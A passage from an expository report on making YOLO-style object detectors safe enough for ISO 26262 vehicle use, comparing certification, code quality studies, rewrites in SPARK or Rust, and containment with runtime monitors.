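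A developer who runs a detector such as YOLO on a certified operating system still has to argue that the detector is safe, because the certification does not cover it. For example, Burke reports in *Safe Travels* that the inspection company TÜV SÜD certified version 5.2 of Nvidia's vehicle operating system, DRIVE OS, to ASIL B, the second lowest of four levels in ISO 26262. According to The Robot Report, the software had to detect failures during operation.

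### How open-source code measures up

Tabani and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Adherence of an Industrial Autonomous Driving Framework to ISO 26262*, compared Baidu's Apollo driving software with the standard's guidance on software design, implementation and testing. They note that much of the software used in autonomous driving was written for the mainstream market, not for cars. Camara and colleagues report that the study found significant gaps, particularly in modules that depend on deep-learning libraries for graphics processors.

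Camara and colleagues studied 178 research projects and found that only 13 (7.3%) had neither a critical error nor a high-severity security problem. Unsafe loading of PyTorch files occurred in 144 projects, and unsafe use of Python's eval function in 106. A project's popularity on GitHub had no clear relation to its number of errors.

The 7.3% figure is a rough guide. Some of the errors may not be faults in the code, because Pylint, the static analysis tool the researchers used, also reports an error when a required library is missing from the computer running the check. The paper's average of 55.7 errors per project also conflicts with its total of 1,612, since that average would make about 9,900. Even a project that passed both tests could fall far short of ISO 26262.

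Engineers can at least assess open-source code. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes a detector based on a small version of YOLOv3, with simpler convolutions to save memory. Its designers chose Darknet partly because they could analyse the source code and possibly show that it preserves the network's design. Their choice does not establish that Darknet's code is sound.

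### Rewriting the detector or containing it

Adelard recommends that organisations consider rewriting safety-critical software in a language with verification tools if suitable ones are not available for Python. One candidate is SPARK, a restricted form of Ada whose tools can prove that a program has no run-time errors such as out-of-bounds access.

Rust offers weaker guarantees but is more widely used. Its compiler rejects ordinary code that uses freed memory or contains a data race, and the program stops if an array index is out of range. If Darknet were written in Rust, its multiplication of layer sizes would still wrap to zero in a normal release build, but the program would stop at the first access to the empty array. A watchdog can handle that crash, whereas the existing C code might fail silently.

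A rewrite can also leave out a lot of code, because a vehicle that runs one fixed network needs no training code and only a few layer types. The software can reserve all its memory at start-up. But the heaviest arithmetic runs on the graphics processor, where there are fewer safe options. Ikerlan (2026), a Spanish research centre, says that the usual ways of developing such software do not fully fit the safety standards. In *Brook Auto*, Trompouki and Kosmidis propose a higher-level language for graphics processors in cars to make certification easier. *SAFEXPLAIN* takes a different approach, with deep-learning libraries that follow safety requirements from the start.

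No programming language prevents wrong labels, swapped colour channels or a threshold test that keeps NaN scores. Rewriting the software in another language can also introduce new mistakes, so the developers would have to compare the new version's bounding boxes with the original's on many images.

Containment leaves the detector unchanged and reduces how much the system relies on it. The detector runs as a separate process, so its memory errors cannot reach the program that controls the brakes. Other software checks the detector's inputs and outputs. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for an emergency braking system that uses an unmodified YOLOv5 and a program that checks for anomalies. This approach is cheaper and lets developers adopt new versions of YOLO more easily.

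The weakness of containment is the quality of its monitors. Dario and colleagues combined their picture check with one on the aircraft's position and another on the values in the network's last layer. Together, the three checks caught 48% of the runway detector's mistakes but also rejected 39% of its correct results. The researchers conclude that such monitors still reject too many correct results for safety-critical use. Containment also needs a safe state to fall back on. Stopping is safe for a golf buggy, but stopping suddenly on a motorway is dangerous.

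The two approaches can be combined because the parts that most need a rewrite are small. The weights loader, the threshold test and duplicate removal contain many of the known silent faults, and each is short compared with PyTorch or OpenCV. The monitors are also short, and the safety of a contained detector depends on them.
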